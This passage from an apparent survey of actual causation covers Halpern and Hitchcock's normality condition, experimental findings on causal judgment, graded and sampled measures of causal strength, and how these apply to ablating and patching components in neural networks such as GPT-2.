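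The definition of a cause then gets one more requirement. Write s(u) for the actual world in context u, and s(X ← x′, W ← w, u) for the witness world. The witness counts only if

s(X ← x′, W ← w, u) ⪰ s(u)

An incomparable witness world fails this condition, just as a less normal one does.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. They observed that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they more readily change something exceptional about it than something routine. Halpern gives the example of a man who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. He would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic.

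The ranking does not affect what would happen under an intervention, which the equations still determine. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this as separating objective patterns of dependence from the norms that influence people's judgments. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, argues that the two can be unified if the model meets certain constraints. A practical reason to keep them separate for a neural network is that the researcher has the exact equations but has to get the ranking from somewhere else.

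### What "normal" can mean

Several kinds of norm can supply the ranking. A default is what someone assumes without further information, for example that a bird can fly. A statistical norm is what usually happens. Moral rules, laws and company policies prescribe behaviour whether or not people follow them. Norms of proper functioning describe how things such as hearts and car engines are supposed to work, although an engine that breaks down does nothing wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock allow any of these norms, and think people often use one in place of another.

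What counts as normal can change what counts as a cause. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so both are but-for causes. In ordinary air, a world without oxygen is much less normal than the actual one, so the normality condition excludes the oxygen and keeps the match. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the condition keeps the oxygen as a cause.

Knobe and Fraser tested how norms affect causal judgment in an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock describe. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one claim, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant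 did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The scale's midpoint is 4, so participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the professor caused the problem. In a version where the professor was also allowed to take pens, his rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. A pass-or-fail condition applied to each candidate separately doesn't predict the rise in the assistant's rating, which is one reason to rank causes by their most normal witness instead.

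Other experiments found that people are more likely to call an action a cause if they think it morally wrong, and Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect with norms of proper functioning. In the pen story, both groups usually take pens, so the difference in ratings has to come from the rule rather than from how often each group takes them. Neurons have no such rules to break, but a researcher can measure how often a neuron is active and, if its function is already known, can perhaps say how it is supposed to work. However, these experiments give little reason to think that frequency alone would reproduce people's judgments.

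### Comparing worlds by typical values

Halpern and Hitchcock give a rough rule for ranking worlds by how typical their variables' values are. A world s is more normal than a world s′ if some variables have more typical values in s than in s′ and none has a less typical value. If some variables have more typical values in s and others have more typical values in s′, the worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

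In the coffee story, people typically add neither poison nor an antidote. The witness world has poison and no antidote. It is more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote but less typical in having the poison, so the two worlds are incomparable in normality and the antidote is not a cause. In the forest fire, lightning and dropped matches are both atypical. The witness world has neither, so it is more normal than the actual world, and both events still count as causes.

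Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical behaviour for an assassin. If it is, the witness world is more typical in both respects and the antidote counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. Whether the antidote counts as a cause therefore depends on whose expectations the modeller adopts.

### Normality in the five-unit network

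Suppose A and B are usually silent in the five-unit network, C, D and E usually have the values they have here, and the output is usually "no". These defaults are consistent, because the margin is 2 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 0 when A and B are silent. If units can only keep their values or go to 0, there are three actual causes under the modified definition, and only one remains after adding the normality condition.

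| Units set to 0 | More typical than in the actual run | Less typical | Witness world | Still an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B, output | none | more normal | yes |
| A and C | A, output | C | incomparable | no |
| B, C and D | B, output | C, D | incomparable | no |

No larger set can replace the two that fail, because every set that changes the output without containing both A and B includes C, and silencing C always moves it away from its default. So only A and B are parts of a cause. C and D contribute to the "yes" the way oxygen contributes to a fire. The condition also excludes E when activations can take any non-negative value, because raising E from 2 to 7 makes it less typical.

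This explains why the network said yes this time better than a list of all the supporters does, but it is a worse explanation of how the network arrives at yes, because it omits C and D, which supply 3 of the 8 points in favour. More generally, a component that already has its default value can never be a cause or part of one, because any change to it makes it less typical.

By the same reasoning, an outcome can have no causes. Rosenberg and Glymour discuss a gardener who waters her plants as usual, and the plants survive. A world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so her watering is not a cause of their survival. Similarly, if all five units had their default values and the output was "yes", nothing would count as a cause of the output. Roughly the same may be true when a language model continues "The dog" with "is", and researchers often want to explain such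 routine behaviour.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a remedy for a similar case, in which a dam holds during abnormally heavy rain and saves a town. The dam's holding seems not to be a cause, because dams typically hold. The modeller can address this by making what is typical depend on the rain, since it isn't atypical for a dam to break in such weather. A researcher could likewise judge how typical an activation is by comparing it with the component's activations on similar inputs instead of all inputs. This helps only if the component's activation varies among those similar inputs.

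### Thousands of activations

The five units don't feed one another, so only the units the tester changes can become more or less typical. In a deep network, changing one component alters many later activations, and if even one of them becomes less typical, the worlds are incomparable under the rule.

Suppose that m downstream activations shift, and that each is equally likely to become more or less typical, independently of the rest. The chance that none becomes less typical is

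(1/2)ᵐ = 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 activations, this probability is about one in a million. It would be small even if each activation were very likely to become more typical. If each had a 99% chance and 1,000 of them shifted, the witness would pass about once in 23,000 times. Real activations often move together, which raises the probability. If the 1,000 activations formed ten groups that each moved as one, again with equal chances, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Adding this restriction may therefore make a test that admitted nearly every component reject almost all of them, for reasons that have little to do with what the components contribute.

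The tester can get around this restriction by freezing more activations, since a frozen activation keeps its actual value and so cannot become less typical. In the earlier example with 10,000 last-layer neurons, the tester froze the 5,000 that would have raised the margin, and the other 5,000 lowered it by 5. Now the tester also has to freeze the roughly 2,500 of these that would become less typical. The remaining 2,500 still lower the margin by 2.5. The component therefore passes whenever the margin is 2.5 or less, rather than 5 or less, as long as its own new value is typical enough.

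Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that it is typical for a variable to follow its equation, so the consequences of typical values are themselves typical. This assumption changes both results. Downstream activations that simply respond to a change count as typical whatever values they reach, so the factor of 2⁻ᵐ disappears. Selective freezing also fails, because a frozen neuron no longer follows its equation.

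But the patched component doesn't follow its own equation either, because its new value isn't the one that the preceding activations would produce. The actual world violates no equations, so the witness world is less normal and is excluded. Only first-layer components avoid this problem, because they depend directly on the input. The input is part of the context, which worlds do not include, so nothing in the witness world conflicts with a first-layer component's new value. Halpern and Hitchcock allow exceptions for specific reasons and make some in their own examples, but a researcher would need such a reason for almost every component in the network.

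A total ranking, in which any two worlds are comparable, would exclude fewer witnesses. Halpern used one in 2008. A researcher could obtain one for a network by scoring each world on how typical its activations are, based on the network's own activation statistics, and adding up the scores. A witness with 501 improvements and 499 equal-sized losses would then pass, as would about half of all witnesses under the symmetrical assumption. The choice between a partial and a total ranking can therefore decide whether the test admits half the witnesses or almost none. Halpern and Hitchcock preferred a partial ranking partly because of the coffee story, where a total one would have to rank the actual world as more normal than a world with poison and no antidote, which they found unnatural.

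### Suzy's throw again

Treating broken equations as abnormal also affects the rock-throwing example. Suzy's throw counts as a cause under the modified definition only because of a world where Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, which breaks an equation. Rosenberg and Glymour quote Halpern as saying that if this world is abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause, and the two throws together are a cause instead, as if the rocks had hit at the same moment. Halpern replies that this world doesn't seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour think he says this only because his definition requires it to be true.

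Their review follows several later versions of the condition in Halpern's book. One compares the probabilities of sets of situations instead of single worlds. Rosenberg and Glymour calculate that Suzy's throw then satisfies the condition only if Billy probably wouldn't throw or is a poor shot, which defeats the purpose of the example. Another version measures how much normality changes between the actual world and the witness, partly by counting interventions. Halpern introduced it for a lamp that is on when two switches match, where person B always copies person A. Intuitively, B's action turns on the lamp. Changing B's switch takes one intervention, but changing A's takes two because B must also be stopped from copying, so this version favors B's action as the cause. For the rock-throwers, however, it either makes both throws causes or gives no answer.

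Rosenberg and Glymour call the result a set of ad hoc corrections. That criticism is fair for a theory meant to match intuition on all the standard stories with one notion of normality. It matters less to a researcher who fixes a ranking before testing any component and doesn't revise it when the results look odd. But that researcher still has to decide whether a broken equation is abnormal. If it is, the lamp, the backup heads and Suzy's throw all depend on exceptions, and if it isn't, selective freezing is allowed again.

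### Verdicts that stop switching

Treating violations of the equations as abnormal stops causal verdicts from switching endlessly as a modeller adds variables. Halpern proves this for the updated definition, provided that the ranking respects the equations of every added variable. That is, no world in which an added variable departs from the value its equation gives in the actual context may be at least as normal as the actual world.

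For a single-variable cause, this is because an added variable can create a new cause only through a witness that holds it at a value its equation wouldn't give, and the assumption excludes every such witness. If the added variable follows its equation, the smaller model already had the same witness. So adding variables can make a single event stop being a cause, but can't make it become one, even if it was a cause in a smaller model. A set of several variables can become a cause as the model grows, but once it stops being one, it can't become one again.

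For a researcher who starts with GPT-2's attention heads and then adds its neurons, this would mean that a head already ruled out could not return as a cause by itself. But the assumption treats the values that the added variables actually took as normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, since the variables people leave out usually have their expected values. The neurons a researcher leaves out may not have theirs. If a neuron is active on one text in a thousand, and was active on this one, the assumption requires a world where it is inactive to count as abnormal, even though inactivity is statistically typical.

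### A train with both tracks blocked

An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, the original and updated definitions count the flip as a cause of the arrival, under the contingency that the left-hand track is blocked. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), an earlier paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, excludes this contingency because a blocked track is abnormal.

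Schumacher then pointed out that the condition doesn't help if both tracks are blocked. The train doesn't arrive, and the flip now counts as a cause of that, under the contingency that the left-hand track is clear. The condition allows this contingency because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. Halpern replied that the modified definition doesn't need the condition here, since it doesn't allow the tester to clear or block a track in either case.

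That reply depends on which variables the model includes. Ned Hall's version of the story also records which track the train took, so it has the same structure as Lee and Bareinboim's light with two circuits. The modified definition then counts the flip as a cause of the arrival, through a witness in which the switch points left and the train is on neither track. Halpern excludes this witness as abnormal because a train should follow the switch, so the abnormality again comes from breaking an equation.

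The problem in Schumacher's case can also arise when testing a network on strange inputs. The condition requires the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened, so the stranger the run, the easier it is to find a witness that qualifies. If an input drives hundreds of components far from their usual values, the updated definition lets a tester restore any of them. One of these changes may bring the margin close enough to zero for a seemingly irrelevant component to decide the answer, just as clearing the left-hand track let the switch decide the outcome.

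### Whether defaults are needed

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, want to drop the ranking altogether. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, they argue that examples like bogus prevention come from poor models and disappear with a better choice of variables. In the coffee story, the modeller can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0. The antidote then fails the updated definition for the same reason as Billy's throw: the victim dies if the assassin uses the poison and this variable is reset to 0. Halpern agrees that this is arguably the better solution, but he still thinks normality is useful elsewhere and notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace it.

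Blanchard and Schaffer also object that defaults "come close to a free parameter", which lets a theorist choose the result. A story about two conspiring bodyguards supports their objection. One adds an antidote so that the other can safely add poison and make them both look like heroes. The second would not have added the poison if the first had not added the antidote. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, since the victim would die if the tester held the poison fixed and removed the antidote. Many people disagree, because the antidote only protected the victim from a threat that it had brought about.

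If the typical values are no antidote and no poison, the witness world is more normal than what happened, and the antidote still counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this way of assigning defaults a subtle mistake. They instead rank the ways in which the second bodyguard's action could depend on the first's. Never adding poison is the most typical, followed by adding it only after the antidote, and then by adding it regardless. In the witness world the second bodyguard adds poison regardless, so that world is no longer comparable in normality with what happened, and the antidote doesn't count as a cause. The ranking is sensible, but probably no one would have chosen it without already knowing which answer it had to give.

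Their own alternative has a similar weakness. Under it, modellers should leave out possibilities they aren't willing to take seriously, such as the Queen of England watering a stranger's flowers. Fischer replies that deciding what to take seriously requires the same judgments about what is normal, and that these now affect the whole model. If a modeller leaves out a variable, nobody can tell whether the modeller thinks changing it would make no difference or thinks the change is too absurd to consider.

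Neither remedy transfers easily to a network. Training determines whether any neuron acts as the neutralisation variable, and a researcher who omits a neuron because its activity seems far-fetched may omit part of the mechanism. The rule about serious possibilities is more useful for choosing a variable's values than for choosing the variables themselves. It gives a reason to allow an activation of 7 but not one of 700, a choice the modified definition left entirely to the modeller. Philosophers also still use defaults. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow, 2023) bases a theory of causation on the distinction between default states and departures from them.

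The remaining objection is that norms make causation subjective, because people disagree about what is normal and moral norms bring in values. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is subjective in this way but deny that this is a problem. Once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, the equations are objectively right or wrong. Statements about actual causes serve a narrower purpose, such as assigning responsibility or, as Hitchcock and Knobe suggest, finding a good place to intervene. Blanchard and Schaffer instead think that people have a norm-free concept of cause and that biases interfere with their use of it. The pen experiment fits both views because it measures what people say, not whether they are right.

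Halpern and Hitchcock also see an advantage in the disagreement. When a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers in hot weather and they die, some philosophers call the failure a cause, some deny that omissions are ever causes, and others say it depends on whether the neighbour had promised. An extended model can represent each view with the same equation and a different ranking. Fischer doubts that philosophers who deny that omissions are causes think absences are more normal, since people usually breathe and lifeguards ought to help. He still recommends keeping the equations and the ranking separate, so that two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about the facts or the norms. Two researchers with the same network can settle any dispute about what a given patch does by running it, so any remaining disagreement is about which activations they regard as normal.

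## Ranking causes by their most normal contingency

The normality condition only sorts candidates into causes and non-causes, but Halpern and Hitchcock also use the normality ordering to rank candidates. This helps explain why people asked what caused a fire usually name one thing, although several things count as causes under the equations. A witness world is a best witness for a candidate if none of the candidate's other witnesses is strictly more normal. A candidate can have several best witnesses, because worlds may tie or be incomparable. One candidate is a better cause than another if its best witness is more normal, and people should be less willing to call something a cause when a rival's best witness is at least as normal. Halpern and Hitchcock start from the updated definition, but the same ranking works for any definition that tests a cause by finding a suitable world in which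 the outcome does not occur.

The comparison with rivals explains the odd result in the pen experiment, where the assistant's rating rose although only the rule for professors had changed. When professors aren't allowed to take pens, the world in which the professor doesn't take one is the more normal witness. When they are allowed to, the two witnesses are closer to equally normal, so the professor is no longer a much better candidate than the assistant. Other data fit the theory less well. *Following the FAD* reports judgments on several variations of a simple scenario that fit the theory no better with normality than without it, though it also proposes a way to repair the version that uses normality.

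### Four views of the unwatered flowers

The case of the neighbour who doesn't water the flowers has three variables. H is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbour waters, and D is 1 if the flowers die:

D = H × (1 − W)

In the actual world, the weather is hot, nobody waters the flowers, and they die. The only witness for the heat as a cause is a world with cool weather and no watering. The only witness for the neighbour's inaction is a world with hot weather and watering. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce four philosophical positions by changing the normality ranking of these two worlds and the actual one. Below, ≻ means "more normal than", ⪰ means "at least as normal as" and ≡ means "equally normal".

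| View of omissions | Defenders | Ordering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Beebee, Moore | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | only the heat is a cause |
| Causes like any other | Lewis, Schaffer | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | heat and inaction are equally good causes |
| Causes of a secondary kind | Dowe, Hall | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | both are causes, the heat a better one |
| Causes if someone had a duty | McGrath | watered ⪰ actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water | inaction is a cause only in that case |

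Halpern and Hitchcock say that Lewis and Schaffer could also keep the secondary ordering but see a smaller gap in normality between the cool world and the watered one. But an ordering doesn't measure the size of gaps, so it can express their view only by ranking the two worlds as equally normal. That tie also makes every neighbour in the street a cause, including those nobody asked. Beebee and Moore's ordering has a different problem, because it isn't always clear what counts as an omission. For example, if the hero of a film survives poison gas by holding her breath, it's unclear whether she did something or merely failed to breathe.

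The closest thing to an omission in a network is a silent neuron. If silence is normal for every neuron, no neuron's silence can be a cause. But if what is normal depends on the kind of input, a neuron's silence can be a cause when that neuron nearly always fires on such inputs. In the same way, a neighbour's failure to water a plant can be a cause when the neighbour had promised to water it.

### A match, a cask of rum and a suicide

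Under grading, a cause can also count as weaker the further it is from its effect. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's loses a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The death depends on every earlier event, but the law doesn't hold people responsible for consequences that are too remote from what they did.

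The death depends on the match only if there is rum near the match, more flammable material near the rum, a policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. All of these are atypical, and a witness for the match has to include them all. A witness for Lloyd's loss has to include only the unstable executive, so the tester can return everything earlier to its typical value. The loss therefore has a much more normal best witness than the match.

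This works because the updated definition lets the tester change the earlier variables. The modified definition holds them at their actual values, so the witness for the loss becomes a world in which an insured ship burns and Lloyd's loses nothing. That world violates an equation and the match's witness doesn't, so the match becomes the better cause. In a deep network, ranking by best witness should likewise favour components close to the output under the updated definition, because the tester can freely set everything before them to typical values, but it should favour components close to the input under the modified definition.

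### Ranking the five units

In the five-unit network, suppose that units can only be on or off, that E keeps its value of 2, and that the other units are silent independently of one another with these chances: 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.05 for D. If we measure a world's normality by its probability, the three actual causes under the modified definition have these witness worlds:

| Units set to 0 | Probability of the world | Compared with the actual world |
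|---|---|---|
| None (the actual world) | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.0152 | – |
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.5472 | 36 times as probable |
| A and C | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0342 | 2.25 times as probable |
| B, C and D | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0008 | 1/19 as probable |

A and B share the best witness and rank first. C also passes the normality condition, but its witness is much less probable. D fails because its only witness is less probable than what actually happened. Degree of responsibility gives A, B and C the same score of 1/2 because it counts only how many units have to change. B and C both contribute 2 to the margin, so the ranking separates them only by how unusual it was for each to be active. It places A and B equally, although A contributes more to the margin.

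Under the partial ordering, C failed because the world without A and C was incomparable with the actual one. Ranking worlds by probability makes every pair comparable, because a change that raises the probability can outweigh one that lowers it. Silencing A multiplies the probability by 9 and silencing C divides it by 4, so the world without both is more probable than the actual one and C passes. If A were silent less than 80% of the time, C would fail, even if C's behavior were unchanged.

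We can also rank the causes without excluding any. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed singling out "the" cause as "invidious discrimination" and thought that a theory of causation should list all the causes. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already represent every dependence equally, and that selecting among causes is part of the purpose of actual causation. For a network, ranking without the cut-off seems safer because it keeps D on the list, in last place, and D does add a point to the margin whenever it is active.

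### Storing the ordering

Because units A to D were independent, four numbers were enough to order all 16 of their states. Without such structure, an ordering quickly becomes too large to write down. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) imagine a doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables: headaches, stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin and head injury. These give 32 possible worlds and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rank them without ties. Storing the equations and one ranking takes nearly 200 bits. With 50 variables, it would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits, or about seven petabytes.

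Their solution comes from Bayesian networks, which store a probability distribution by recording how each variable depends on a few others. An ordering of worlds by normality can often be stored in the same way, even if it doesn't consist of probabilities. The causal equations reduce the size further, because the modeller can derive most of the ordering from them and list only the exceptions. For example, if a head injury produces headaches, a world with the injury and a headache is usually more normal than one with the injury and no headache.

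In a transformer, a component can depend on every component in the earlier layers, so the tables are large. An attention head in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 132 heads in the layers before it, which have about 5 × 10³⁹ joint settings even if each is only on or off. The researcher already has the equations, since they are the trained weights. But an ordering derived from them ranks any state that breaks an equation below the actual run. Nearly every patch breaks one, so the list of exceptions would include almost everything of interest.

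### One lucky contingency

Compact storage makes it quick to compare two worlds, but the tester still has to search exponentially many worlds for the best witness. With so many worlds to search, a component can rank highly because a single contingency happens to be very normal.

In the earlier example, removing a component shifts the margin by 0.001 through each of 10,000 last-layer neurons, up through half of them and down through the other half. Freezing the 5,000 that would raise the margin makes it fall by 5. If the ordering treats the neurons as independent, and each neuron's value with the component is as probable as its value without it, then every mixture of frozen and responding neurons is equally normal. The hand-picked mixture is then as good a witness as any other, so the component can rank as high as one whose removal would change the answer whichever neurons the tester froze.

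If the tester instead tosses a coin for each neuron to decide whether to freeze it, the change in the margin averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a fall of 5 is 100 standard deviations away. A score that averages over random contingencies would therefore be practically 0, which makes sense for a component whose removal has no net effect.

Averages can also miss real causes. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but 20 other throwers, including Billy, would each have hit it if all the earlier rocks had missed. Her throw makes a difference only if the tester freezes all 20 misses. If a coin toss decides whether to freeze each miss, this happens in about one in a million trials, and 10,000 trials have a 99% chance of never producing it. Suzy's average score would therefore be practically 0, even though she broke the bottle.

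### Necessity and sufficiency

Several measures replace the most normal contingency with a probability-weighted score. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) multiplies the probability that the outcome would not occur without the cause by the probability that the cause is absent. Oxygen scores close to 0 as a cause of fire because it is hardly ever absent.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, add a term for the cases in which the cause is present. The strength of C as a cause of E is

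κ = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S

N, or necessity, is the probability that E would not have occurred without C, with other variables fixed, for example at their actual values. S, or sufficiency, is the probability that C brings about E when the other variables vary. P is how readily people imagine each value, which Icard and colleagues assume reflects both how common and how acceptable the value is. The formula corresponds to a procedure in which a person repeatedly imagines C as present or absent, tests sufficiency if it is present and necessity if it is absent, and records how often the test succeeds.

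Let A be a second possible cause. If E needs both C and A, then N is 1 and S is P(A), so

κ = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A)

and C becomes a weaker cause as it becomes more normal. If either is enough and both occur, N is 0 and S is 1, so κ = P(C), and C becomes a stronger cause as it becomes more normal. Nobody had tested this reversal. Icard and colleagues did so with stories such as one about a motion detector, which goes off either when two people are in a room or when one is. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a person or event caused the outcome. After exclusions, 426 people took part in the experiment on rules and 370 in the one on frequencies.

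| Norm | Structure | Rating if the cause broke the norm | Rating if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal occurred with both kinds of norm. It is hard to explain as a by-product of blame, since the person who broke the rule got a lower rating when either person's action was enough to cause the outcome. Ranking by best witness doesn't predict the reversal, because when either cause is enough, both have the same witness, the world where neither occurs, so they tie whatever the norms are.

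The formula covers models with two causes and one effect. Icard and colleagues do not specify which variables to hold fixed when testing necessity in larger models, and the ranking of the five units depends on that choice. If the other units keep their actual values, no unit is necessary, and κ is 0.10 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.23 for D. D ranks first because it is nearly always on. If any contingency that satisfies the updated definition can establish necessity, N is 1 for all four, and κ becomes 1.00 for A, 0.96 for B, 0.42 for C and 0.28 for D, which reverses the ranking.

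### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, avoid separate tests of necessity and sufficiency. They propose that people imagine many alternative ways the situation could have gone, and judge C to be the cause of E to the extent that C and E are correlated across them. The alternatives stay close to what happened. The probability of imagining that a background variable X has the value x is

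s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if x is the actual value and 0 otherwise, Pr(x) is its ordinary probability, and s sets how closely the imagined cases follow the actual one. Every other variable follows from its equation.

In their example, Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from one box (a 10% chance) and a blue ball from another (a 40% chance). With s at 0.73, the value that best fitted their experiments, she draws green in 76% of the imagined games and blue in 84%. Across those games, winning has a correlation of 0.75 with drawing green and 0.58 with drawing blue, so green, the less likely draw, is the better cause.

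Quillien and Lucas compared the measure with data from nine earlier studies. In one, Americans judged how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused his victory. The measure fitted all nine well, and predicted judgments about teams slightly better than a model partly based on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. But the measure of necessity and sufficiency and correlation with s at 0 also fitted well, so the team ran four experiments with three or more possible causes. The results favoured correlation with alternatives close to the actual case. In *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), which used chance events and both near and remote causes, a newer model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones.

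For the five units, correlation, adjusted for how often each unit is on, ranks the supporters in order of their contributions. The table also gives the chance that a unit would decide the output if the others took random values.

| Unit | Responsibility | Best witness | Chance of deciding the output | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.547 | 0.832 | 0.46 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.547 | 0.721 | 0.39 |
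| C | 1/2 | 0.034 | 0.184 | 0.18 |
| D | 1/3 | 0.0008 (fails) | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Both averages separate A from B, which responsibility and the best witness cannot do, but the order of A and B depends on s. When s is 0, the correlation is 0.67 for B and 0.58 for A.

Estimating the correlation by sampling takes little compute, even in a large model. About 10,000 runs give an estimate to within roughly 0.01, regardless of the number of other variables, but this is too coarse to distinguish D from an unconnected unit. Using the simple correlation also requires that nothing influence both the cause and the outcome by separate routes. Neurons in one layer share their inputs, so a researcher would have to intervene on each neuron and use Quillien and Lucas's more general formula, which averages the effects of interventions. Quillien and Lucas also set pre-emption aside, because they assume that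 people rule out non-causes such as Billy's throw before comparing the remaining candidates. Their measure can't rule out these non-causes itself because it doesn't freeze any variables.

### Sampling what to freeze

Urbaniak and colleagues keep the freezing but replace the search with sampling. Their measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact, scores a variable X as follows:

1. Draw the chance events in the model.
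2. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes X, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the candidates. The usual choice is the model's own distribution given what happened upstream, without values too close to the actual ones.
4. Run the model once with the candidates at their actual values and once with the alternatives.
5. Count a success if the outcome occurs in the first run and fails in the second.
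6. Repeat, and multiply the share of successes by the probability that a randomly drawn set of candidates includes X.

Their example is a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. Her gender seems to be the main reason, since the bank probably never checked her credit. Without freezing, her credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If the sampler sometimes freezes whether she failed a check, gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. (These figures are products of two separate averages. The procedure above would give 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit.) Credit is meant to keep a positive score, because the bank may have checked her.

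The procedure has no minimality clause, however, so a variable can score above zero only because of other variables in its set. Suppose the sampler draws sets of on/off units from the five-unit network, with E fixed and every set equally likely. Switching off the set changes the output in 75% of the sets that include A, 62.5% of those that include B or C, and 50% of those that include D. The figure would be 44% for an added unit with no connection to the output. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that a positive score coincides with actual causation under certain conditions, but this way of drawing sets can't meet those conditions. Drawing one candidate at a time would give the unconnected unit 0, but it would also give 0 to A, B, C and D, none of which changes the output when switched off alone.

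A third run would solve this. The tester would also run the model with X restored and the rest of the set still changed, and count only the draws in which X makes the difference. A would then score 5/8, B and C would score 3/8 each, D would score 1/8, and the unconnected unit would score 0.

In Urbaniak and colleagues' tests, the measure agreed with actual causation on all ten checks in a small artificial model that included overdetermination and pre-emption. Exhaustive search exceeded the 60-minute limit at 17 variables on inexpensive hardware. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and identified the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. The team also applied the measure to a working property-valuation model trained on millions of data points.

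The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which is at the top of that range, but it has far more neurons than that. The benchmark was also easier than a network in that freezing additional variables never hid a cause that was already exposed, so the sampler lost little by trying only small sets. This isn't true in the example with 10,000 neurons, where freezing the right 5,000 makes the component look decisive, but freezing the other 5,000 as well cancels the effect.

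## Using a network's own activation distribution as the standard of normality

All these rankings depend on how normal each activation is, and the frequencies for units A to D were invented. With a trained network, a researcher can measure the frequencies by running the network on many real inputs and recording its activations. This suggests counting a contingency only if its activations, including the contrast value, are on-distribution, meaning that the network produces them on inputs from a stated distribution. The researcher could then check the records to see whether an activation of 7 or 700 is a serious possibility.

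In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who patch networks already assume the resulting states are realistic, but often don't test this assumption. In some experiments, researchers multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

### Replacement values as defaults

Ablating a component means putting something in its place, and the replacement works like a default value. The table shows the usual methods applied to the five-unit network. Units A to D are silent as often as before (90%, 80%, 20% and 5% of the time) and E is always at 2, so the output is "no" on 76% of inputs. The last column lists the minimal sets of units whose replacement changes the actual "yes" to "no".

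| Method | Replacement | Most normal value | Values for A, B, C, D | Sets that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | silence | 0, 0, 0, 0 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C, D} |
| Mean ablation | average over reference inputs | the average | 0.3, 0.4, 1.6, 0.95 | none |
| Resample ablation | value from a random input | the most frequent value | random | {A, B} in 72% of draws, {A, C} in 18%, {B, C, D} in 0.8% |
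| Optimal ablation | constant that disturbs the outputs least | the least disruptive value | 0, 0, 2, 1 | {A, B} |
| Paired prompt | value from a chosen similar input | the value on that input | depends on the pair | depends on the pair |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, even though it seems neutral. In a transformer, later components may depend on even an irrelevant component's usual contribution to the running sum. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more likely than mean ablation to push later components off-distribution. In its experiments, zero ablation also required larger circuits to maintain performance. However, zero is the most typical value for a neuron that is usually inactive.

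Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. It sets A to 0.3, although A's activation is always 0 or 3. With all four units at their averages, the margin is 0.25 and the output is still "yes", even though the network outputs "no" on three quarters of its inputs. A researcher who used only mean ablation would conclude that the "yes" had no causes.

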